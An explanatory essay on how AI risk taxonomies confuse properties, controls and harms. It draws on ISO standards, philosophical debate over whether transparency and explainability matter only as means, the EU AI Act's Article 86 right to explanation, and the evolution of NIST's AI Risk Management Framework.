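# Properties, controls and harms in AI risk taxonomies: how they get mixed up and what follows

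## Properties, risk sources, harms and controls: the terms and a running example

An AI risk taxonomy is a sorted list of the ways artificial intelligence systems can fail or do damage. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics publish these lists, and organisations that build or buy AI systems use them to decide what to look for, what to measure and what to spend money on. Many of the lists mix things people want to protect, such as health, privacy or fundamental rights, with things people do to protect them, such as explaining a model's output or having a person supervise it.

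A good example is *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post by Leone de Castris, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in the UK. It condenses four risk management frameworks into a table with one column for sources of risk and another for hazards. The sources that arise when a system interacts with its surroundings include autonomy, misuse, social context and human oversight. The hazards include damage to health and safety, damage to property, inaccurate outputs and lack of accountability.

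The table lists human oversight beside misuse, although organisations add oversight to make autonomous systems less dangerous. Leone de Castris explains in the surrounding text that supervisors with poor skills or short attention spans can themselves be a source of danger, but the table gives only the term. Lack of accountability is also oddly placed, because having nobody at a company answer for a machine is hardly the same kind of harm as being injured by it. The entries in the column of sources are also worded inconsistently. "Lack of explainability" refers to an absence, while "data privacy" refers to something good that someone might lose.

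A mixed list puts properties, controls and harms side by side as items of one kind. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, collected more examples, including a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm and a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists security breaches beside monetary loss as a type of harm. They propose separating risks, which lie in the future, from harms, which have already happened. This does not fully solve the problem, because an inadequate fail-safe is not itself an injury, whether past or future. What matters is its role in causing one.

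### From property to harm

The running example is a hypothetical hospital whose emergency department uses a model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The model uses each patient's notes and vital signs to produce a score that determines how long the patient waits. Staff see the score but not the reasons for it. In a year, 1,000 patients arrive with a serious condition. The model scores 50 of them too low, nurses notice 30 of those errors, and the hospital misses the other 20.

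| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What a system is like or can do, whether or not anyone is hurt | The model is opaque |
| Risk source | Something that, alone or with other things, can give rise to harm | Opacity, together with the model's errors and the staff's reliance on the score |
| Event | Something that happens, or fails to happen when people expect it | A wrong score that nobody notices |
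| Harm | Damage or loss to people, their rights, property, society or the environment | A missed diagnosis and the injury that follows |
| Control | A measure that people take to make harm less likely or less severe | A second reader, who looks again at every low score |
| Objective | What an organisation or a framework sets out to achieve or protect | Patients who survive and recover |

Most of this vocabulary follows ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization. Safety engineers often say "hazard" for risk source and "safeguard" or "mitigation" for control. The first four terms form a causal chain:

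property → risk source → event → harm

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for general-purpose AI, where they describe risk sources as causally upstream of harms.

Opacity shows why the chain needs a step between property and harm. An opaque model that never erred would miss no patients. Opacity becomes a risk source only when a model makes mistakes and the people who rely on it cannot easily spot them. The wrong score is also a step before the harm. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, points out on its blog that incorrect information injures people only indirectly, through a chain of causes. If a nurse catches the error in the first minute, the patient is no worse off.

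ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards that is usually cited as Guide 51, limits harm to injury to health and damage to property or the environment. Gipiškis and colleagues also include negative social developments. The broader definition suits AI better, since a model that rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity can do serious harm without injuring anyone or damaging their property.

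Controls can act on any link. The hospital could retrain the model so that it errs less, display the reasons behind each score so that nurses notice more errors, pay for the second reader, or station a team in the waiting room to treat patients who get worse. For products in general, Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because people might not follow it. Documentation and explanations for the people who operate an AI system are controls much like those in the last category, so by the guide's reasoning they should not replace a better design.

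A fundamental objective, such as fewer deaths, is one that an organisation wants for its own sake. A means objective, such as better documentation of its models, is one that it wants because it serves another objective. The hospital's annual plan may list both as goals without distinguishing them.

### One word in several roles

The six terms name roles, and the same thing can have different roles in different chains. ISO notes that an event can itself be a risk source. Gipiškis and colleagues count the inadequacies of controls among risk sources, and add that some controls create risks of their own. The hospital's second reader could be an example of both. If a tired clinician approves every low score without really checking it, the department relies on a safeguard that no longer works. Rereading also takes clinicians' time away from treatment. So a list of risk sources can include "human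 oversight" if its author explains what might go wrong with the oversight.

"Transparency" is the term that shifts most between categories. The standard ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) treats it mainly as a property of a system whose stakeholders receive relevant information about it. The standard also covers the transparency of an organisation, which concerns how the organisation communicates its activities and decisions. Publishing documentation is an action, and Gipiškis and colleagues accordingly list the documentation of training data as a risk management measure. Leone de Castris lists "lack of transparency" as a risk source.

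Disclosure can also be a risk source. In the 2025 standard, ISO/IEC suggests that organisations weigh whether a disclosure might do more harm than good. Its example is publishing the earnings of the workers who labelled a dataset, which can intrude on their privacy. An entry that reads only "transparency" could mean any of these.

### Three questions for sorting an item

When an item on a list is ambiguous, three questions usually settle its role:

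- Who is worse off if only this changes?
- What does it act on?
- Could something else do the same job?

Asking who is worse off separates harms from nearly everything else. If the triage model became more opaque overnight but every patient still received the same treatment at the same time, nobody would be worse off. By contrast, if one more patient's stroke went untreated for three hours, that patient would be worse off even if nothing else changed. The opacity example assumes that an explanation has no value to patients apart from its effects on their care, which philosophers dispute.

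We can identify controls by asking what each item acts on. The second reader acts on wrong scores, and a fail-safe acts on a malfunction that has already begun. A stroke is not a control because it doesn't act on any other entry in the list; the other entries are there to prevent it.

Something is a means if a substitute could do its job. A more accurate model, or a rule that a doctor sees everyone within half an hour, could do the second reader's job, and a hospital that found a cheaper way to catch the errors would lose nothing by dropping the second reader. It could not replace the patients' recovery in the same way. Damage to property is a slightly harder case because insurance can replace a burnt shed, but the owner is still worse off until the insurer pays.

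By these questions, Microsoft's "inadequate fail-safes" are clearly a missing control, and hence a risk source. If nothing malfunctions for a year, nobody is worse off because the fail-safes are inadequate. A working fail-safe acts on malfunctions, and another device could do the same job. "Lack of accountability" is harder to classify. It is mostly a missing control too, because people take more care when they will have to answer for the result. But a patient whom the model has failed, and who then finds nobody obliged to investigate or apologise, has arguably suffered a further wrong. In that case, "lack of accountability" would be better split into two entries.

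### Two definitions of risk

Part of the confusion comes from international standards, which define risk in two ways. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives can be of any type and at any level of an organisation. In Guide 51, risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act uses the Guide 51 definition almost word for word (European Commission, *Article 3*). Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as product safety legislation at heart, which explains the choice.

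The two have coexisted for a long time. ISO/IEC (2002), an early vocabulary of risk management, referred readers to Guide 51 for safety questions. But the division between them is untidy. The EU's railway agency is a safety body, yet its glossary entry, ERA's *Risk*, reproduces the ISO 31000 wording.

The harm-based definition is the stricter filter. Guide 51 makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of a hazardous event, and on the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide gives no formula, but in a simple case one can multiply. For the hospital:

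1,000 serious cases × 0.05 scored too low × 0.4 of those errors unnoticed = 20 missed patients

A more accurate model lowers the 0.05. Explanations and second readers can lower the 0.4. If the hospital buys an explanation tool and the nurses still catch 30 of the 50 errors, the model is more transparent, but 20 patients are still missed and the risk, on this definition, is unchanged.

Under ISO 31000, many more things count as risks. Once the hospital adopts "every model has full documentation" as an objective, uncertainty about whether the paperwork will be complete is a risk, even if no patient's care depends on it. A poor audit or a bad newspaper story counts in the same way. An organisation may manage whatever risks it likes, but problems arise when someone copies an item from its risk register into a list of dangers to the public without stating the objective it threatens. Leone de Castris,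 who calls the two approaches "organisational" and "product safety" and tries to combine them in one table, warns that the methods that make a product work as intended may differ from those that stop it from hurting people.

The AI Act deals mostly with harms, but it also counts some rule breaches as incidents. Article 1, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, names health, safety and fundamental rights as what the law protects, and includes democracy, the rule of law and the environment among those rights. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The last item is a rule breach, which can happen without harming anyone. Some product regulators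 also substitute compliance for harm. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) notes in its risk lexicon that they use the likelihood of compliance in place of the likelihood that a hazard causes harm. Compliance is then a proxy measure, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to observe.

### How older fields separated the roles

Computer engineers faced the same confusion decades before anyone published an AI risk taxonomy. A joint committee on terminology began work in 1980, and its line of work led to a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* divides the subject into attributes, threats and means. Attributes are the properties people want a system to have: availability, reliability, safety, integrity, maintainability and, for security, confidentiality. Threats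 are faults, errors and failures. Means are techniques for preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults.

The threats (faults, errors and failures) form their own chain. A fault is the cause of an error and can lie dormant for years. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. In the triage model, a gap in the training data is a fault. It stays dormant until a patient with an unusual presentation arrives, when it produces an error in the model's calculations. The failure occurs when a wrong score appears on the nurse's screen.

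Avižienis and colleagues also show that whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The model's developer treats the wrong score as the failure that needs explaining, while the emergency department treats it as one of several faults, which a good second reader would keep from causing a failure in the department's care.

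Their separation is imperfect because the taxonomy lists both safety and maintainability as attributes, which leaves open which attributes matter for their own sake. Safety, which they define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, is close to an end in itself. People want maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification, chiefly because it keeps a system available and safe. The taxonomy does still separate repair techniques from the attributes they serve. In 2004 the four engineers were already complaining about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction" of supposedly new concepts for the same means, attributes and threats.

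HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004), the British government's guide to risk management, gives departments a related rule, which is not to define a risk as merely the converse of an objective. Its example is a traveller who must take a train from A to B for a meeting. "Failure to get from A to B on time" is not a useful statement of risk because it only negates the objective. "Being late and missing the meeting" gives the impact without the cause. The absence of a buffet on the train does not affect the objective. "Missing the train causes me to be late and miss the meeting" is acceptable because it links a cause to a consequence and so suggests a control, such as leaving earlier. Bad weather that stops the trains also counts as a risk, since the traveller cannot prevent it but can make a contingency plan.

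"Lack of transparency" and "lack of fairness" fail this test wherever transparency or fairness is the objective. In the Treasury's style, the transparency risk would read: "Nurses cannot see why the model gave a low score, so a wrong score goes unnoticed and a patient with sepsis waits four hours." A reader can then ask how often this happens and whether showing reasons on the screen would change it.

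The current edition, *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (updated in June 2025), keeps the rule alongside the ISO 31000 definition of risk. It divides its sample risks into columns for cause, event and consequence, and correctly lists missing controls among the causes. In one example, poor assurance mechanisms and a failure to monitor a supplier's finances lead to a failure to plan for the supplier's collapse, which leads to a failure of service. The rule is evidently hard to follow, because another of the book's own sample events, "Failure to manage within departmental finances", is difficult to distinguish from the converse of an objective to stay within budget.

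## Is transparency valuable only as a means?

If an explanation has value to patients apart from its effect on their care, an opaque triage model harms those who don't get one, even if it never delays treatment. Many writers on AI ethics assume that explanations have no such value, and NIST, the US standards agency, says that people often frame transparency as instrumental. If these writers are right, an organisation may replace transparency with anything that serves the same purpose better, as the hospital may replace its second reader. Otherwise, a person who gets no explanation has lost something that matters in itself, and some mixed lists are less mixed than they look.

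### Canca's argument

Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, sets out the case for treating transparency as a means. Cansu Canca directs AI Ethics Lab, which had collected about 100 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and research bodies. Many of them put principles of two kinds side by side without saying how they relate. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) had already surveyed the same sort of document and found a convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility and privacy, which is a mixed list by Canca's standards. The argument has four steps:

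1. Some values matter for their own sake. Canca takes three from bioethics: respect for autonomy (people's ability to run their own lives), avoiding harm and doing good, and justice. The principles that invoke them are core principles.
2. Transparency, explainability, privacy, consent and accountability matter only to the extent that they protect those values. They are instrumental principles.
3. Instrumental principles are therefore interchangeable. A developer can replace one with another, or use one to support another, depending on what protects the core values best.
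4. So an instrumental principle that does not suit a case poses no deep ethical dilemma. Real dilemmas arise when core principles conflict.

Canca supports the second step by saying that nobody thinks something is good solely because it is transparent. People want transparency so that they can understand, engage with and audit the systems that affect them.

Under this scheme, Canca considers explainability crucial when a risk-analysis system helps judges set bail and parole, because it lets judges and defendants engage with the system and monitor whether it is fair. But nobody needs to know how a system that optimises a car's energy use arrives at its settings. Drivers need to know what it does and whether it is safe, and developers need to test it rigorously. Canca would give up explainability in this case if it made the car less safe.

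Canca's contrast between the bail system and the energy optimiser shows that explainability is not always necessary, but not that it is valuable only as a means where it is necessary. The bail system is used to judge people and the energy optimiser is not. Someone who thinks people deserve reasons whenever others judge them, even if giving those reasons serves no further purpose, can therefore agree with Canca that explainability is necessary for the bail system and not for the energy optimiser.

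The sorting is still useful in practice. In AI Ethics Lab's *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (2020), Canca's group applies it to Duplex, a Google system that makes appointments over the phone in natural-sounding conversation. Google's seven AI principles included privacy, safety and accountability, but not transparency. Starting from autonomy, the group adds two requirements that a check against Google's list alone would have missed: Google should make clear whether people are talking to a machine, and it should not deceive them.

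### Enabling principles and Robbins's critique

Canca credits one earlier document, a 2018 paper by Luciano Floridi and colleagues for the AI4People project, with sorting its principles by type. They kept four principles from bioethics and added explicability as an "enabling" principle. Herzog (2022) explains in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* that explicability covers both the intelligibility of AI systems and accountability for them. Herzog argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness in medicine, for instance in the contact between patient and physician.

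An enabling principle seems instrumental in Canca's sense, but it is not necessarily interchangeable with other principles. If people must understand why a decision went wrong before they can hold anyone responsible for it, then explicability is still a means, but one with no substitute.

Floridi had earlier denied that transparency is an ethical principle in itself. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) call it a "pro-ethical condition". Disclosure enables ethical principles when it supplies information they depend on, as when Ford recalled 13 million tyres that were prone to blow-outs. It impairs them when the information is false, partial or excessive, as in the accounts Enron published before it collapsed. It can also be neutral, as when a computer notifies its user that an e-mail has arrived.

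Transparency could be valuable for its own sake even though it can do damage, since people can sacrifice too much for things they value in themselves. Cases where transparency neither helps nor harms are better evidence that it is only a means. If disclosure were good in itself, every e-mail notification would do a little good, even if it had no useful effect.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against the principle of explicability. If Robbins's daughter hits her brother, Robbins wants a reason, but if she starts to dance, a shrug is enough. Nobody concludes from the first case that all children must be "explicable". Robbins argues that a decision needs an explanation if it could harm someone, including by violating their rights, whether a person or a machine makes it.

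Many AI systems make no such decisions. Robbins's best example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On average, it detects an arrest 30 seconds faster than human operators do, with an accuracy of 93% against their 73%. A rule that all AI must explain its outputs would prohibit this software, even though callers need accuracy from it rather than explanations. Robbins also says that the software cannot cause harm, which is too strong. Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss an arrest they would otherwise have caught.

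The "catch" of the title concerns decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan. To check a model's explanation, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that programmers could then write those considerations into ordinary software instead of using machine learning. This is the weakest part of the critique, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones and their weights. A nurse who saw that the triage model had given a patient lower priority for arriving by taxi would overrule it, but could not write a formula that sorts patients as well as the model does.

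### Explanations for the people whom decisions affect

Robbins thinks explanations should go mainly to the person who uses the algorithm, such as the physician rather than the patient or the loan officer rather than the applicant, because that person controls the decision. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead with the people affected by a decision. Officials in Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

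In Vredenburgh's account, those teachers lacked the means of "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities that people need to act within institutions: having some say in the rules, planning their conduct to meet them, and contesting mistakes. Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders, and concludes that when such an institution leaves people unable to do these things, its power over them is neither legitimate nor fair.

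A protection counts as a right only if it serves a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, serves that interest better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden. Vredenburgh and Canca conflict over the comparison with alternatives. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. He never got an explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, used that to file a discrimination complaint. So evidence of unfair treatment seems to have been enough to file a complaint without an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and that they can't tell whether they have grounds for complaint unless they know why an employer considers a score relevant.

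Vredenburgh calls explanations "necessary means" to self-advocacy, which concedes Canca's second step but rejects the third. For self-advocacy, people need to know the rules, the reasons for them, and what generally helps someone to satisfy them, but not the details of the model. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, the system would record 1,000 dollars for every fortnight and could demand back benefits that the person had rightly claimed while out of work. Anyone who knows the method can see this error without reading the code.

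Other philosophers doubt that explanations are so hard to replace. *No right to an explanation* argues that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* holds that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends securing the same goods by judging the systems on their outcomes. An outcome test would catch a welfare formula that bills thousands of people wrongly, but it would do much less for an applicant who wants to know which qualification to get before applying again. Vredenburgh's case is strongest for applicants like this, because planning requires information in advance, which a later audit cannot supply.

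### When a means is part of the end

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, goes further than Vredenburgh. He accepts that explanations serve fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because unexplainable systems can dehumanise people. He gives separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualisation. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, treat explanation as a moral duty, which they think gives a fuller moral account than rights do.

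A defender of Canca could reply that the goal is to prevent dehumanisation, and that explanation is one means of doing so. This reply works if opacity is only a cause of dehumanisation, but it fails if refusing people any reasons is itself a way of treating them as less than persons.

Something can contribute to an end as an ordinary means or as part of that end. A taxi to the concert hall is an ordinary means to hearing a symphony, and a bus would do as well. Hearing the first movement is part of hearing the symphony, so anyone who skips it hasn't heard the whole work.

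A fair hearing may be related to just treatment in this second way. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, separates reasons for explanation that concern outcomes from reasons that concern procedure, and cites legal theorists who hold that defendants must have a chance to speak even when the court would reach the right result without them. Suppose two guilty people receive the same correct sentence, but one answered the charges in court and the other got the verdict by post from a machine that is never wrong. If the second person still has a complaint, a hearing is more than a way of getting verdicts right. Someone who cares only about outcomes will say that we only think the second person has a complaint because we are used to a world where courts that refuse to listen convict innocent people. This is difficult to refute, since nobody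 has experience of a court that is never wrong.

A hearing requires reasons for the decision, because nobody can answer a charge without knowing what it is. But these reasons need not come from the model. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system scores incoming claims. The insurer pays the high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who examine them without AI assistance. A claimant who is refused can ask the employee who made the decision for the reasons, even though the model is opaque.

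Buijsman also argues against the view that an accurate model makes explanations unnecessary. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the decision using the model's output and may trust the model too much or too little, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. Experiments on whether explanations correct this misplaced trust have had mixed results.

### Privacy, accountability and human oversight

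Canca's claim that privacy is instrumental is hard to reconcile with another of Canca's examples. Scientists want to build a system that diagnoses a dangerous, highly contagious disease. They need a great deal of personal data that they cannot fully anonymise, and asking for proper consent would cause delay and more infections. Canca calls this a real dilemma, because ignoring consent and privacy would violate people's autonomy. Yet if privacy and consent were interchangeable with other protections, the scientists could use one of those and the dilemma would disappear. Canca could answer that no substitute is available in this case. That is reasonable, but it means that interchangeability has to be checked case by case, whereas in the third step of the argument it follows from being instrumental.

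Turilli and Floridi classify privacy differently, listing it with accountability among the ethical principles that transparency can enable or impair. Suppose a hospital clerk reads a neighbour's psychiatric notes out of curiosity, tells nobody and never acts on them, and the neighbour never finds out. Most people would still say that the clerk has wronged the neighbour, because control over who knows such things is part of running one's own life. Canca may therefore be right that the value of privacy comes from autonomy, but nothing else can take the place of privacy in that sort of autonomy. Encryption, anonymisation and access logs, by contrast, are controls, and a hospital can replace any of them with something that protects its records better. On a risk list, "privacy" could refer to a harm, such as the neighbour's loss, or to a missing control, such as an access log.

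According to Canca, accountability serves justice by assigning responsibility and avoids harm through deterrence. Inspections or a safer design could replace much of the deterrence. An insurance fund can compensate a patient whose sepsis the triage model missed, but the patient does not learn from the payment who was at fault or why. Turilli and Floridi point out that accountability also depends on information. A team that writes documentation can therefore reasonably treat accountability as its goal, even though the hospital wants accountability partly to keep patients safe.

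Human oversight is the most clearly instrumental of the three. Buijsman's insurer pays claims automatically, without anyone reviewing each payment first. The company checks the system regularly to keep it accurate, and claimants lose nothing by being paid by a machine. An employee who clicked "confirm" on every refusal would formally be overseeing the system but would give claimants no hearing. Some people object to any machine making the final decision about prison or medical treatment, however well it performs. Their objection is about who may hold authority over a person, and a supervisor who watches a dashboard does little to address it.

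### Article 86: is a missing explanation a harm?

The EU's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation. The right, as set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers bad for their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Like Vredenburgh's modest explanations, these need not cover the model's inner workings.

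The right does not apply to systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. Canca would recognise these limits, because such systems are closer to the car's energy optimiser than to the bail system. The European Commission left the right out of its first proposal, and it entered the Act after negotiations between the EU institutions, according to an essay published by AlgoSoc.

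Suppose a bank uses a system covered by Article 86 and ignores an applicant's request for an explanation after refusing a loan on sound grounds, so the applicant would not have got the loan anyway. Under Guide 51, the bank's silence is not a harm, because it injures nobody and damages no property. If harm includes loss to people's rights, the silence is a harm, because the bank has withheld an explanation that the law grants the applicant. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and lawyers could argue over whether Article 86 creates such an obligation.

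A legal right to something does not show that the thing is valuable for its own sake. A law can entitle shoppers to a receipt, although a receipt is useful only for returning goods or proving a purchase. The wording and setting of Article 86 suggest that the explanation it grants is also a means to something else. In the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's page *Article 86*, the article is in a section headed "Remedies". Steptoe describes the explanation as a foundation on which people exercise their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

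The law does prevent the bank from satisfying the applicant's claim to an explanation by buying a more accurate model, even if accuracy would do applicants more good on average. So a risk register could fairly record the bank's failure to explain its decision as a harm to the applicant's legal rights, separately from any money that other applicants lose through wrongful refusals. It should not record the model's opacity in the same way, because the bank may be able to explain its decision without being able to explain the model.

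### What survives of the distinction

Canca's second step holds up well for explainability as a property of a model. Vredenburgh's teachers and Buijsman's claimants need reasons for what an institution did to them, and a readable model is one of several ways to provide those reasons. The third step does not follow from the second, because something valuable only as a means can still be irreplaceable.

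The fourth step then fails when there is no substitute. Suppose an opaque bail model leads judges to wrongly jail 40 of 1,000 defendants, an explainable one leads them to wrongly jail 60, and defendants cannot contest their scores without an explanation. With the opaque model, judges wrongly jail 20 fewer people, but none of the 1,000 can contest their scores. In Canca's terms, this is a real dilemma because avoiding harm conflicts with respecting autonomy, even though it began as a choice about an instrumental principle. It is unclear how often designers face such a choice. Robbins treats the trade-off between explainability and power as widely acknowledged, while Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy.

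Asking whether something else could serve the same purpose is still a good way to find the means on a mixed list, as long as one also asks whose purpose it is. A judge who wants to know whether the bail model is biased may learn as much from comparing its results across groups as from an explanation. That comparison does not help a defendant whose file contains someone else's conviction. "Lack of explainability" is a risk source when the worry is that judges will miss the model's errors. But if a court jails a defendant without giving reasons, the defendant has a separate grievance that a more accurate model would not remove.

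## NIST: from three classes to one list of characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It lists explainability and transparency alongside safety, privacy and fairness. NIST's early drafts had sorted these characteristics into three classes, which NIST dropped in August 2022. The framework lost less from this change than it might seem, because the classes had never separated means from ends.

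### The draft taxonomy of October 2021

Congress directed NIST to write the framework in a law of 2020. NIST then asked the public for information and proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a short draft paper, built on the replies. By then there were twelve items, which NIST called "risk sources" and divided into three classes:

- Technical attributes are under the designers' direct control, and standard tests can measure them. NIST listed accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security.
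- Socio-technical attributes depend on how people perceive and judge a system. This class held explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias.
- Guiding principles are broad social values that nobody can measure in the same way in every field. NIST chose fairness, accountability and transparency.

Five of the twelve items show how the classes relate to preventing harm. The last column of the table, which is not NIST's, comes from asking who would be worse off if only that item changed and whether something else could do the same job.

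| Item | Class in 2021 | How people judge it, according to NIST | Means or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Technical | Error rates and similar statistics | Means |
| Explainability | Socio-technical | Whether users understand how the model works | Means |
| Safety | Socio-technical | Decisions by experts, such as drug regulators | End |
| Fairness | Guiding principle | Cultural standards and court cases | End |
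| Transparency | Guiding principle | Whether users can get the information they need | Mostly a means |

NIST sorted the items into three classes by how people judge them. A script can compute an error rate with hardly any human input. The US Food and Drug Administration convenes panels of experts to judge the safety of new medical devices, and societies settle what counts as fair partly in court. Sorting this way is sensible for planning an evaluation, because a hospital could use it to work out which results a computer can produce and which require a meeting. But it puts safety in the same class as explainability, and fairness with transparency, so a reader who wanted to know what the hospital is trying to protect would have to sort each class again.

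The classes were imprecise even as a guide to measurement. NIST gave transparency as an example when it defined the socio-technical class, but then listed it among the principles. It did the reverse with privacy, which it gave as an example of a principle and then listed as a socio-technical attribute. It put security in the class that standard metrics can measure, although it admitted that researchers were still developing the metrics.

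At the end of its entry on transparency, NIST says that people often frame transparency as an instrumental value, a means to a broader one such as accountability. But NIST puts both in the same class, without indicating that one might serve the other.

NIST also mapped its classes onto three policy documents: the OECD's AI principles, the EU's ethics guidelines and a 2020 US executive order on the government's own use of AI. This mapping made the third class even more mixed. The class took in human agency and oversight from the EU's guidelines, and the executive order added respect for the nation's values and a requirement that agencies regularly monitor their systems. Unlike respect for values, monitoring is a control, because people do it in case a system fails and could stop if it never did.

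The name "risk sources" also fits badly, because the paper uses the same words for the characteristics of a trustworthy system and for the sources of its risks. Readers have to work out that "accuracy", as a risk source, means a lack of accuracy. Transparency, explainability and interpretability raise a further problem, because NIST says that efforts to increase them assume that *perceptions* of risk come from missing information or knowledge. If the hospital gives its nurses a leaflet about the triage model, they may think the model less risky even though it still misses 20 patients a year. A very good explanation could instead make them trust the model less, since seeing the reasons behind its scores might help them find more mistakes.

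### Why NIST dropped the classes

The first full draft of the framework, in March 2022, kept the three classes. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at UC Berkeley wrote that the differences between technical and socio-technical characteristics were "not at all clear-cut". According to the draft, people must use judgement to choose the metrics and thresholds for the socio-technical class. The researchers replied that this is true of all three classes.

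They were right about that. The share of serious cases that the triage model scores too low is a technical measurement that a computer can produce, but the hospital has to decide whether missing 5% of those patients is acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to at least add a note about the overlap, and suggested that the categories might be unhelpful. They also asked why NIST had picked fairness, accountability and transparency as its guiding principles when its own taxonomy had cited others, including human oversight and environmental well-being. The draft was also inconsistent about the three principles, since its opening page named equity instead of transparency.

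Another organisation that commented on the March draft appreciated the distinction between machine issues and human issues but, after applying the draft's objectives to real uses of AI, could not see what the distinction added. It feared that separate categories would encourage people to evaluate the two kinds of issue separately. It also asked why NIST had singled out bias as the harm to be managed when fairness already had its own section. That question is close to the one about means and ends, because managing bias is one way to make a system fair.

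The case for the classes is stronger than anyone seems to have made it at the time. An organisation that treats explainability as a technical property may run a tool that generates explanations, record that it ran, and never check whether any nurse understood the results. NIST warned against this by putting explainability in a class that requires human judgement. The warning is weaker when NIST states in a single sentence that all characteristics require judgement.

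NIST removed the classes from the second draft in August 2022. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) commends the agency for removing a "confusing split" and for confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgement. NIST was answering a complaint about measurement. Putting all the characteristics in one list solved that problem but left means and ends as mixed as before.

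### Seven characteristics and a figure of harms

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Four are pairs: "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient", "accountable and transparent", and "explainable and interpretable". The other three are that the system is safe, protects privacy, and is "fair with harmful bias managed".

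NIST's diagram gives the list a little structure. "Valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. Neither relation shows which characteristics people want for their own sake.

Several of the seven characteristics combine a means and an end, most clearly "fair with harmful bias managed". In 2021 NIST called the absence of harmful bias arguably a necessary condition for fairness. AI RMF 1.0 adds that it is not sufficient, since a system can make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. "Accountable and transparent" also pairs an end with a means. Here NIST replaced its 2021 remark about instrumental value with the statement that accountability presupposes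 transparency. This is a stronger claim because it rules out achieving accountability without transparency.

A separate figure near the front of the document gives examples of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. NIST revised this figure separately from the characteristics. Barrett and colleagues had asked for an extra column for harms to society or the environment, and the second draft added environmental harms to an existing column. The figure does not show which characteristic protects against which harm. In the caption, NIST says only that trustworthy systems, used responsibly, can mitigate negative risks.

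The framework's definition of risk combines those in two international standards, ISO 31000 and Guide 51. As in ISO 31000, consequences can be good or bad. For bad consequences, NIST defines risk as a function of the size of the harm and its likelihood, much as Guide 51 does.

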